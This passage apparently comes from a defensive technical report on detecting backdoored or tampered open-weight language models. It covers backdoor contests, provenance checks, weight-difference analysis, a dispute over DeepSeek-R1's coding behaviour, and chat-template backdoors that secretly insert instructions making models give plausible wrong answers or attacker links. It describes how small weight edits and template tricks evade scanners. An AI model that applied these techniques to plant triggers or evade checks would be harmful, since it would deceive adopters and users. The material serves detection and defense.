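These theorems rule out a detector that is guaranteed to catch every backdoor, but they do not show that backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning are undetectable. Those backdoors have no cryptographic protection and often respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Some attacks also cannot rely on a signature as the trigger. An attacker who wants unsafe code whenever a user names a certain company, for example, has to use a trigger that a tester could guess. An adopter who has the developer's original file can detect any change to a copy by comparing the two, however the attacker made the change. A user may also be able to neutralize a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for some tasks in which the correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern.

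### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026 Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3. Entrants could download the complete weights, but each model was over 600 GB, so few could run them. Jane Street also provided an online service that returned the models' replies and internal activations. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, written by an entrant, describes waits of several minutes for a batch of results and a daily quota. Entrants could run a smaller warmup model, with about seven billion weights, on their own hardware. Jane Street did not name the base models, but entrants identified them from the configuration files and weights.

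Jane Street announced the results on May 12. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* both summarize the announcement and give the same counts. Kruger reports about 100 entrants.

| Model | Trigger | Target behavior | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | The first 15 digits of pi | Spells out the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
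| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with dots and the letter O | Works out the next board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbors are alive. A three-by-three board has only 512 possible states, so a tester could try them all in minutes, but would first have to think of testing boards. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the entrant had made little progress with prompts and activations, and on the last day compared model 1's weights with the base model's. The tokens "O" and ".O" stood out. After Google's Gemini suggested what they might mean, the entrant typed in a small board, and the model counted each cell's neighbors and produced the correct next board. It did not do this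 when "Solve this:" came before the board or when the board used the letter X, so even a tester who tried boards could have missed the behavior.

The warmup model's trigger, by contrast, was broader than Jane Street intended, and the golden ratio often appeared when someone just mentioned pi. Yet the official trigger hardly worked in tests that one entrant posted in *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a thread started by Jane Street's ricsonc. The entrant tried six versions of pi, from 11 to 16 digits, with two system prompts and 100 samples of each combination. The golden ratio appeared in 8 of about 1,200 replies. At that rate, someone who guessed the trigger correctly would have a 99.3% chance of missing the backdoor on a single try, and would need about 450 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it.

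### False leads

Entrants also found much strange behavior unrelated to the backdoors. Kruger spent six weeks on the contest, recorded over 5,000 test results and announced in March that all three large models were solved. The supposed trigger for model 1 was a system prompt giving the date as October 2025. The model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times with that prompt but refused without it. Other months and years had no effect, which made the finding look specific. Another entrant congratulated Kruger on completely solving the challenge.

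All three answers were wrong. Kruger now attributes the behavior to the base model's tendency to play along with a role. The analysis of model 1's weights had turned up many dots and O's, but Kruger dismissed them as noise and pursued the more readable word "October".

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a more cautious investigation that met the same problem. The entrant asked model 1 for a function that checks a login. Normally, the function compared hashed passwords, which is safer than comparing the passwords themselves. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", it compared plain passwords. Removing the colon or changing the year to 2026 restored the safer code. This looks very much like a planted trigger, but the prompt "Hello." also made it compare plain passwords, and Jane Street's answer was entirely different. The finding would still matter to someone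 adopting the model, since the code is unsafe whether or not anyone intended it.

Control experiments did not always settle whether a trigger was a real backdoor. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes an automated search for strings that made each large model repeat a particular word. The same search found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3, which made the researchers more confident that their results reflected real backdoors. But they had doubts about the result for model 1, where the word was "ODE", which has no evident connection with the Game of Life. They wrote that they had no principled way to separate backdoors from quirks of the model or side effects of their own methods.

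The contest was easier than an adopter's task in one way, because entrants knew that every model had a backdoor. An adopter has to decide whether there is one at all, and false leads as convincing as these could make them reject a clean model. But most entrants were working in their spare time, and many relied on a slow service because they could not run the models themselves. About 100 people failed to solve models 2 and 3 in a few weeks, though a well-funded team might do better.

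### The $51,200 challenge

In July 2026 the security company Vulcora offered a bounty for recovering the secret trigger of a backdoored model. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* presents seven models made from SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, a small language model. One is a teaching example with a published trigger, five are decoys, and one has a secret backdoor. The bounty doubled every day until July 20, reaching $51,200. Before the contest, Vulcora published a cryptographic commitment to the answer so that anyone could later confirm that the company had not changed it.

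Each of the seven files is about 861 MB. The base model's 135 million weights would take 540 MB at 32 bits each, so the files contain considerably more data than the original. Anyone comparing one with the base model would notice this, but it doesn't distinguish the backdoored model from the decoys. The backdoor is also stricter than the one in Jane Street's warmup model. According to the model card *protora mbd challenge 3*, only the exact trigger works, so a search can't use near misses to find it.

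Vulcora tried several published backdoor scanners on the models. Some were designed for image classifiers and could not be used. All the others missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. Vulcora thinks this is because scanners look for statistical traces of training, which its method of constructing the backdoor doesn't leave. The company develops its own detection tools, so it has an interest in showing that existing ones fail, but it published the models and offered to run any scanner people suggested.

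Vulcora reported in its closing article that the backdoored model had looked the least suspicious of the seven. A scanner that ranked the models at random would rank the backdoored one least suspicious one time in seven, so this single result can't show that scanners systematically rate backdoored models as less suspicious. But an adopter who chose the model with the cleanest scan would have picked the backdoored one.

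## Telling a tampered release from a disclosed fine-tune

An adopter can rarely prove that a checkpoint has no backdoor, but can often find out whether its publisher described it truthfully. The method used to change a model does not show whether the description is truthful, because honest publishers and attackers use the same methods. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups altered DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that avoids some topics sensitive to the Chinese government. Some fine-tuned it on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and others removed the weights most associated with censorship. Mithril also made a targeted edit to create PoisonGPT, so a scanner that flagged every such edit would flag the uncensored R1 too.

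A release counts as tampered because of how the change relates to what the publisher said about it. An adopter can test this with three questions:

1. Is the publisher who it claims to be?
2. Which base model and which changes does the publisher declare?
3. Does the measured change stay within that declaration?

The third question depends on a precise answer to the second. If a publisher writes only "improved version", no measurement could contradict the claim. A description such as "fine-tuned from Gemma 4 31B to draft English contracts" is much easier to check, because the model's contracts should change while its medical answers and Python code should stay roughly the same.

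All three answers are relative to the declared base, so an honestly quantized copy of a backdoored model would pass the test. The adopter therefore has to ask the same questions about the base model, and about any earlier model it came from, until they reach a release they have an independent reason to trust.

### What a hash or signature proves

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file gives a different code, so an adopter who has the developer's hash can confirm that a copy is identical to the original. A hash posted beside the download is much weaker evidence, since an impersonator can post the hash of an altered file.

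A digital signature also identifies the signer. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces version 1.0 of a tool that checks a model's files against a signature and the expected signer's name. IBM explains how to verify its Granite models against an IBM email address, though it still calls the feature experimental.

Google (2023) argued that signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because an altered model would either fail the check or be traceable to whoever signed it. Traceability protects only adopters who look closely at the signer's name. The "EleuterAI" account could have signed PoisonGPT with its own valid signature.

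According to NVIDIA, signing lets a team confirm that a model came from a trusted source and that nobody has altered it. The adopter still has to decide whether the source deserves that trust. A backdoored model can carry a valid signature, so signing does not protect against a dishonest publisher or an insider who can sign files.

Google also proposed recording how a model was built, using a specification called SLSA. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, plans to add details such as training data sources to its signature format. A publisher could still sign a false account of the training, but the signature would make it hard to deny later that the account was theirs.

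### What model cards and base-model tags declare

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* recommends that publishers describe a model's intended uses, limitations, training settings, datasets and test results in a model card. Publishers can upload a model without a card, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that over 60% of models on the Hugging Face hub had no card.

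The base-model tag is narrower. It gives only the base's name and the new model's relation to it: fine-tune, adapter, merge (a blend of several models) or quantized copy. The hub infers the relation unless the uploader sets it. An adopter can't learn from the tag what the model now does differently. The tag also omits the base's version, although developers sometimes revise a release, as Google did with Gemma's chat template.

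Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that nobody verifies the tag. Their tool compares samples of a model's weights with those of possible ancestors and reports an inconsistency only if the weights contradict an explicit claim by the publisher. This is a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but a dishonest publisher can avoid being flagged by leaving the field blank. An adopter should treat a blank field as a failure to answer the second question.

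Popular models often have thin documentation too. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automated tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. It found training datasets for 39%, training settings for 25%, technical limitations for 17% and safety risks for 10%. The true figures are probably higher, because the tool appears to miss some information. It found no statement of intended use for any model, although large developers routinely write one.

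Even a complete model card contains only the publisher's claims. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, warns in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* that model cards do not guarantee a model's origin.

### Five cases

| Release | Tampered? | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful quantized copy | No | Repeating the conversion from the original weights gives the same values |
| Labeled model with its refusals removed | Not if that is the only change | It refuses less, but matches the base model on unrelated tasks |
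| Altered model sold as the original | Yes | The file does not match the developer's hash or signature |
| Fine-tune with undisclosed steering | Yes | Its answers favor a product or view more than the base model's do, and training records show that the publisher arranged this |
| Accidental defect | No | Training records show an unintended cause |

Hugging Face advises publishers to tag quantized copies as quantized, link them to the original model and document any difference in performance. To repeat the conversion, an adopter also needs the software version, the settings and any sample text the publisher used. Without these, the adopter can measure only how similar the weights are, and a light fine-tune can be as similar to the original as a quantized copy. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool labeled one openly declared fine-tune a quantized copy because training had barely changed its weights.

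Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that refusals have been removed. A publisher who uses such a label has disclosed the change, so the model is not a tampered release. It may still be dangerous, and Hugging Face removed one such model that its creator had marketed for offensive cyberattacks.

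Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine" and does nothing else. An adopter can test that claim by checking, for example, whether the modified model writes code as secure as the base model's. An "uncensored" label is no assurance about anything else in the download. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found models described this way whose files also contained a Windows trojan.

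**An altered model presented as the original.** The warning on PoisonGPT's page would have given a careful reader an honest answer to the first question. The release failed the second and third because Mithril did not disclose the false fact it had put into the model.

Publishers also make the opposite false claim, presenting someone else's model as their own work. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Llama3-V, which others showed in 2024 to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Such a claim is a false answer to the second question, but it is not tampering unless the publisher also changed the model's behavior and hid the change.

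A publisher might fine-tune a model to give shopping advice and also train it to favor one company, without mentioning the company on the model card. An adopter could ask the fine-tune and its base the same few hundred questions. If the base recommended that company in 20% of its answers and the fine-tune in 60%, the fine-tuning would have changed more than the card disclosed.

This is harder to measure when a model has no suitable base to compare it with. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with models from other developers on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. In all ten categories of question, R1's answers differed more from the other models' answers than those differed from one another. But a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not stand out, so two services offering "DeepSeek-R1" may not behave alike. Most of the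 comparison models were Western, and a different selection could have changed the result.

**An accidental defect.** In September 2025 DeepSeek (2025) released an update to its V3.1 model and told users its output would have "no more random chars". Anyone running the older version could see the stray characters but could not tell what caused them, and the release note does not explain it.

When a model's behavior goes beyond what its publisher declared, the adopter should hold off using it, whether the cause is deliberate steering or an accident. The publisher can correct an accidental defect, but deliberate steering is a reason to distrust everything else that publisher has uploaded.

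### Why weights cannot show intent

Two publishers could fine-tune the same base model on the same 50,000 coding examples, including 300 in which the request names a certain company and the code has a security hole. One publisher might have planted those 300 examples, while the other copied them from a website without noticing. If both use the same software and random choices, they get identical weights, so inspecting the weights can't show which publisher was dishonest.

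Weights and outputs can still show that an accident is unlikely. BadSeek inserted a script from its creator's domain, a behavior that a model would hardly learn from ordinary data. But the weights would be the same if a company had unknowingly published such a model after someone else poisoned its training data. Evidence about the publisher's intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the training data, internal messages or the publisher's response when someone reports the problem.

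A harmless accident can also look like a backdoor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins increasingly often. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which worked through a system prompt, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of other responses. A tester with access only to the outputs would have found a system prompt that seemed to trigger a strange behavior.

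OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in training. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to responses generated without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI could establish this because it had the training records, which adopters of an open-weight model usually lack.

### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1

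In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned certain political topics. The researchers tested the full open-weight model, without the filters in DeepSeek's app. They wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. In one version, they told the model that it was writing code for an industrial control system based in Tibet. They ran every combination five times, for 30,250 responses per model. Another language model scored each response for security. In a sample of 85 responses that a person had also scored, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

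Vulnerable code appeared in 19% of R1's responses without any added phrase and in 27.2% with the Tibet phrase. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike calls an increase of almost 50%. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses. If the baseline also comes from 250, and the responses are independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Among 120 altered prompts, three or four would then differ this much from the baseline even if none of the phrases had any effect. CrowdStrike reports that several phrases had statistically significant effects but does not show the calculation.

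CrowdStrike's evidence of political training is stronger. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost never refused. R1 sometimes drafted a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. Because the researchers ran the model without outside filters, the refusals must have come from the weights.

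CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training to meet them taught R1 to associate certain groups with something bad, which could then have affected its code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behavior in unrelated ones. An earlier report on the tests, Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, partly fits this explanation. R1's code for the Islamic State was more flawed than its code for Tibet or Taiwan, which suggests a general response to groups described as bad more than a plan to sabotage China's opponents. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the exact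 intent speculative.

Kroiz and Singh, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result in four ways. They first followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its political phrases and a control, running 20 tasks five times each. They then replaced the 1-to-5 security score with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. Next they tested whether the phrases made R1 worse at programming in general. Finally, they ran 282 prompts from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests that checks code with fixed rules instead of a language model. None of the four attempts showed a noticeable difference.

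These results do not refute CrowdStrike's. The first test had only 100 responses per phrase, too few to detect a difference between true rates of 19% and 27.2% more than about 28% of the time. It also rated about 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a political phrase, far above CrowdStrike's 19%, so the tasks or the scoring must have differed considerably. Kroiz and Singh note that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that they have no background in security.

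Testing whether the effect exists would require rerunning CrowdStrike's exact prompts and scoring with about 410 responses per phrase, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the reported size. Distinguishing deliberate sabotage from a side effect of political training would require DeepSeek's training data and reward records.

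## Comparing a checkpoint with the base model it claims

An adopter who has both sets of weights can compare a checkpoint with its declared base by subtracting one set from the other, which shows where they differ. This doesn't require training records or running either model. A program can load one tensor (a single table of weights) at a time, so an ordinary computer with sufficient disk space is enough.

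### The procedure

1. Download the base from its developer's own account and record the revision, the identifier that the hub gives each version of a repository. An adopter who doesn't specify one gets the latest version, which may be newer than the one the publisher started from.
2. Compare the hashes of the weight files. If they match, the weights are identical and the comparison is over. A mismatch proves little, because splitting the same weights into a different number of files also changes the hashes.
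3. List the names and shapes of the tensors in both models. A fine-tune normally has the same list as its base, so the publisher should explain an extra vocabulary row or a missing layer. GGUF files use different names, and llama.cpp also reorders the rows of some attention tables in Llama models, so the program has to undo these changes first.
4. Convert both models to the same precision and subtract each base tensor from its counterpart. The result is the weight difference, ΔW.
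5. For each tensor, calculate how large the difference is, how concentrated it is and what rank it has.

The relative size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in ΔW, divided by the same quantity for the base tensor. The number of tensors and entries that changed indicates how concentrated the change is, as do any rows that changed far more than the others.

Measuring the rank of ΔW requires a singular value decomposition, which writes ΔW as a sum of rank-one matrices like the ROME update. Each matrix has a singular value that gives its size. The squares of the singular values add up to the squared size of ΔW, so dividing the largest square by the total gives the share of the change that lies in a single direction.

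### What different changes look like

The figures below are invented. They describe one tensor with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, in a 16-bit model with 300 tensors.

| Release (invented figures) | Tensors changed | Entries changed in this tensor | Relative size of change | Share in largest direction | Share in largest 16 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy | 0 | 0% | 0% | – | – |
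| Conversion from 16 to 32 bits | 0 | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Four-bit quantization | 224 | Over 99% | 8% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Merged LoRA adapter, 16 columns in B | 224 | 85% | 1% | 25% | 97% |
| Full fine-tune | 300 | 80% | 1% | 3% | 15% |
| ROME-style edit | 1 | 80% | 2% | 99% | 99% |
| Edit to three rows | 1 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 70% | 100% |

The LoRA adapter can change the tensor in only 16 directions. The other 3% comes from rounding the merged weights back to 16 bits. A full fine-tune is not limited to a fixed number of directions. Counting changed entries would not distinguish a ROME-style edit from a fine-tune, because the edit changes most entries of its tensor. The edit's rank and its confinement to one tensor would distinguish it.

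A backdoor doesn't always leave a distinctive change in the weights. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that the warmup model differed from its base only in the feed-forward matrices, and that the difference had one dominant direction. In the three large models, only certain attention matrices had changed, and the pattern was less clear-cut. Training a harmless adapter on the same matrices could produce a similar pattern.

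Quantization noise makes the comparison harder. In the table, rounding changes the tensor by 8%, while the LoRA adapter changes it by only 1%. But rounding errors are spread over thousands of directions, while an edit may use just one. If s is the typical size of a weight and the errors are random, the largest singular value of the noise is about 2 × √4,096 × 0.08s, or 10s. The ROME-style edit has a singular value of about 0.02 × 4,096s, or 82s, and would still stand out. If the adapter's change is divided evenly among its 16 directions, each has a singular value of about 10s, which is hard to distinguish from the noise.

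Repeating the quantization on the base, with the same software and settings, avoids most of this problem.

### Testing whether a checkpoint descends from the base

If two tensors are unrelated but have weights of similar size, the relative size of their difference is about √2, or 141%. A publisher could also produce a figure like this from the claimed base by reordering the model's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but makes direct subtraction meaningless. An adopter therefore can't conclude from the figure alone that the publisher lied about the base.

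*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started from separate random weights. Each feed-forward layer has thousands of units, and every order of them is equally likely at the start of training. Any resemblance between unit 812 in one model and unit 812 in an unrelated model would therefore be a coincidence, but unit 812 usually does resemble unit 812 in a fine-tune of the same model.

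The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once. It then measures how well the pairs keep their original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. If four units have partners in positions 1, 2, 4 and 3, the squared distances add up to 2 and r is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The test converts r into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this well by chance. It then combines the p-values from all layers.

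Of the 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama-7B, 69 were related. The test identified all 69, with p-values too small for the software to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. For ordinary training methods the p-values are exact, so an adopter who uses a threshold of 0.001 will wrongly link one unrelated pair in 1,000.

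Reordering the units defeats this version, so Zhu and colleagues built another that uses two tables feeding the same units. A publisher who reorders one table must reorder the other in the same way to keep the model working, so the test pairs the units separately for each table and checks whether the pairings agree. Its p-values were close to zero for all the related pairs, even after the researchers retrained single layers from scratch. The p-values are not provably exact, but on 141 unrelated pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

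Other tests compare what the models compute internally. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, ran 200 samples through two models and recorded the activations. For each model, they calculated how similar every pair of samples looked, then measured how closely the two sets of similarities matched. Their measure, centered kernel alignment, is

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

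X and Y hold the two models' activations, and HSIC measures how strongly two sets of data depend on each other. The score is 1 if the similarities match perfectly, and reordering the units does not change it. Models derived from Llama-2-7B, including a four-bit copy, averaged 0.96 against the original, while unrelated models averaged 0.24. These averages do not measure how often the comparison would misclassify a model.

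*AWM* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared weight matrices instead and classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs correctly, in under 30 seconds. Because the test included only 90 unrelated pairs, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Cisco's open-source Model Provenance Kit, which runs without a graphics card, got 4 of 111 pairs wrong, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). All four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers.

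Simpler statistics can mislead. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared how the spread of the attention weights changes from layer to layer. It found a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, and concluded that Huawei's model appeared to derive from Alibaba's. Huawei denied it. In *Who Built This Model?* (2026), Chen, Shang and Liu found that a measure of this kind gave overlapping scores to independently trained models and to different-sized models from the same series, which may share a developer and training methods but not weights. Correlating the overall size of the weights in each layer separated these two groups better, but all the methods they tried gave high scores to models that shared a base.

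Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SeedPrints*, warn that researchers have mostly evaluated such tests on fine-tunes, where detection is easier. This matters less to an adopter checking a declared fine-tune. A bigger problem is that two fine-tunes of one base are also related to each other. If a publisher claims to have started from Llama 2 but started from someone's backdoored version of it, the checkpoint would pass. PoisonGPT would also pass, because it was a descendant of GPT-J.

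### Testing a model through its answers

Someone who uses a model through an online service can't see its weights, but can compare its outputs with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parents and unrelated control models, and counted how often the suspect chose the same next token as each of the others. They accepted a parent only if the suspect agreed with it significantly more often than with every other model, using a z-test of two proportions corrected for the number of comparisons. For example, if the suspect agreed with the claimed base on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35%, the gap would be about four standard errors.

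On two collections totaling over 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the relationships that existed, and 90–95% of those it reported were real. With more prompts, it found more relationships but also reported more false ones. Its accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of controls, and with only four random controls for the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real.

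The test also depends on how the prompts are formatted. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, tried it on 770 pairs of models. In many pairs, the original took plain text and the suspect used a chat template. At a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, the test found 19% of the related pairs, while their own method, Stemma, found 88%. Stemma uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model seldom does. When both models took plain text, the older test was slightly better at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones, but Stemma found more related pairs at the 1% threshold. Neither test was designed for a provider who deliberately disguises a model's answers.

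A developer that recorded the order of its training data can use another test. Models tend to memorize later training examples better, so *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probabilities to texts that came later in the original model's training. Across over 40 fine-tunes of open models, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six.

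### An edit to 6,092 numbers

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how small a backdoor edit can be and whether comparison with the original model would expose it. The study, named Neural Sentinel after its software, covers attempts to insert triggered outputs into 18 models. The main example is Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters, which Tanveer edited to produce a short marker word in response to a trigger. The edit took 300 steps and under six minutes. It changed 6,092 parameters, about 0.0002% of the total, in the table that represents input tokens and the one that scores output tokens.

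On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most probable next token matched the original's at every position tested. The average KL divergence between the two models was 0.000015, compared with 0.057 between two GPT-2 models that Tanveer fine-tuned in the same way but with different random choices. A reviewer who relied on these prompts would have seen nothing wrong, though eight are too few to show that an edited model would answer normally in general.

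Subtracting the original weights exposed the edit. Tanveer measured how much each row of a tensor had changed and flagged any row whose change was more than three standard deviations above the average. This check flagged three rows across the two tensors, while a check based on singular values flagged only one of the tensors.

The highest row score was 226 standard deviations. If exactly one of N rows changes, its score is √(N − 1), however small the change. Phi-2's vocabulary tables have 51,200 rows, and √51,199 is 226.27, exactly the score in the study. The score therefore shows that only one row changed, and a harmless correction to that row would have scored the same.

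Phi-2 was also the most favorable case for the attacker. Tanveer compared six edited models with their originals, and only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for changes on ordinary prompts. Phi-4-mini became almost useless at predicting ordinary text. An attempt to make Phi-2 produce a longer output, a request to use a software tool, failed after 10,000 steps. The study therefore doesn't show that such a small edit could install a complicated behavior.

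Tanveer then tried to hide edits from the comparison, for example by keeping every row's score below three or spreading the changes over several rows. None of the nine completed attempts produced the intended output, but in one of the models the attack had failed even without these restrictions, and a more determined attacker might succeed.

Telling a malicious difference from a harmless one is harder. Tanveer fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B twice with the same LoRA settings, once on harmless examples and once to install a backdoor. Both versions had changes in 196 tensors, and their highest row scores were 14.1 and 14.6. The comparison flagged both, so an adopter could tell that training had changed the model but would need another method to find out what the changes do.

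The study's scanner can also work without the original weights, and Tanveer ran it this way on 22 models. It labeled four of the five backdoored models as backdoored, but it labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious, so a "suspicious" label is of little use in deciding whether to accept a model. Tanveer had refined the scanner on these same models, and some of the backdoored ones were repackaged versions of one edited Llama, so the results are a poor guide to how the scanner would perform on unfamiliar models.

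### When the base is missing or compromised

A publisher may not name the base model, or the base's developer may have withdrawn it. An adopter can try to identify an unnamed base by subtracting each candidate's weights from the checkpoint's and looking for a small difference, which worked for the Jane Street models. For a broader search, Cisco's kit can, according to SecurityWeek, compare a model's fingerprint with a database of known models to find its closest relative. If no copy of the base survives, an adopter can't do the subtraction even if they know its name.

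A compromised base is more dangerous, because a backdoor present in both models cancels out when their weights are subtracted. If someone fine-tuned BadSeek to write better documentation and honestly named it as the base, the weight difference would contain only the changes from the documentation training.

If an insider has altered the developer's official files, an adopter who saved an earlier copy could subtract that copy from the checkpoint instead. An adopter who saved only a hash of the earlier file could tell that the file had changed, but not where.

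## Checking chat templates, tokenizers and generation settings

An attacker can change how a model behaves without changing its weights, by editing the chat template, the tokenizer or the generation settings. Comparing the downloaded weights with the developer's would then show no difference.

### How a template adds hidden instructions

A chat template is a small program, usually written in the Jinja2 language. The inference engine (the software that runs the model) executes it before every reply. The template has to be a program because some conversations include a system prompt or a list of tools, which need their own formatting. Because it is a program, it can also check whether the user typed a certain phrase.

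Fogel and colleagues reduce the attack to one rule. Let m be a conversation, T(m) the text that the developer's template makes from it, and p an instruction written by the attacker. The altered template T′ gives

T′(m) = p followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

When the trigger appears, the altered template adds an instruction to the system prompt, ahead of anything the application's programmers wrote there. Developers train models to give system prompts priority, so the model tends to obey. The change takes fewer than ten lines, and templates can run to hundreds of lines. Without the trigger, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original.

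Many applications screen users' messages for planted instructions. Such a filter normally runs before the engine applies the chat template, so it checks only the harmless message that the user typed and misses the instruction that the attacker put in the template. A log that stores only the messages also omits that instruction. A filter on the model's replies could still catch a suspicious link, but a wrong date would look like any other answer.

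The security company Pillar Security disclosed this technique in July 2025. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) demonstrated it on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which added a malicious script when asked for a web page but otherwise answered normally. Pillar also found that Hugging Face's repository page displayed the template from only the first GGUF file, so an attacker could put a clean template in that file and a poisoned one in the smaller version that most people download.

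Hugging Face replied that the issue was how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and planned no immediate change. LM Studio, a desktop app that loads embedded templates automatically, replied that users were responsible for choosing models they trust.

The problem extends beyond GGUF. Düzgün points out that models in other common formats have the same kind of template in a separate text file. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a tokenizer with an altered template, alone or with a model.

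### Tests on 18 models

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with one billion to 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the original and the altered template, both with and without the trigger, and used 500 factual questions in each of the four conditions. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger phrase was used with the altered chat template. Neither the phrase nor the template made much difference alone. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla moved to the United States in 1881 instead of 1884.

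In the Llama family, larger models followed the instructions more reliably. Llama-3.2-1B still answered 19% of the triggered questions correctly, while Llama-3.1-70B answered 0.2% correctly. Qwen3-4B was the main exception to the general drop in accuracy, still answering 68% correctly. Fogel and colleagues found that models better at following instructions were more vulnerable, but they don't claim to have shown causation.

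In a second test, the hidden instruction asked for a link to an attacker's website. On average, the models included it in 90% of triggered replies when it was visible, 81% when it was concealed in a comment and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it without the trigger. Repeating the tests on three of the models in four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang) gave similar results. This was expected because all four engines apply the template that comes with the model, so switching between them offers no protection.

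### Tests on agents

An agent is a model that can act through software tools, for example by sending email or running commands. Fogel and colleagues tested three models as agents on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and report 3,868 episodes in total. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted. When the attack was inactive, this happened in at most 0.8% of AgentDojo episodes.

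| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, altered template without trigger | Agent Security Bench, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

On Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS-20B often chose the attacker's tool even without the trigger, so the template accounts for only about half of its 33.5% rate of choosing that tool.

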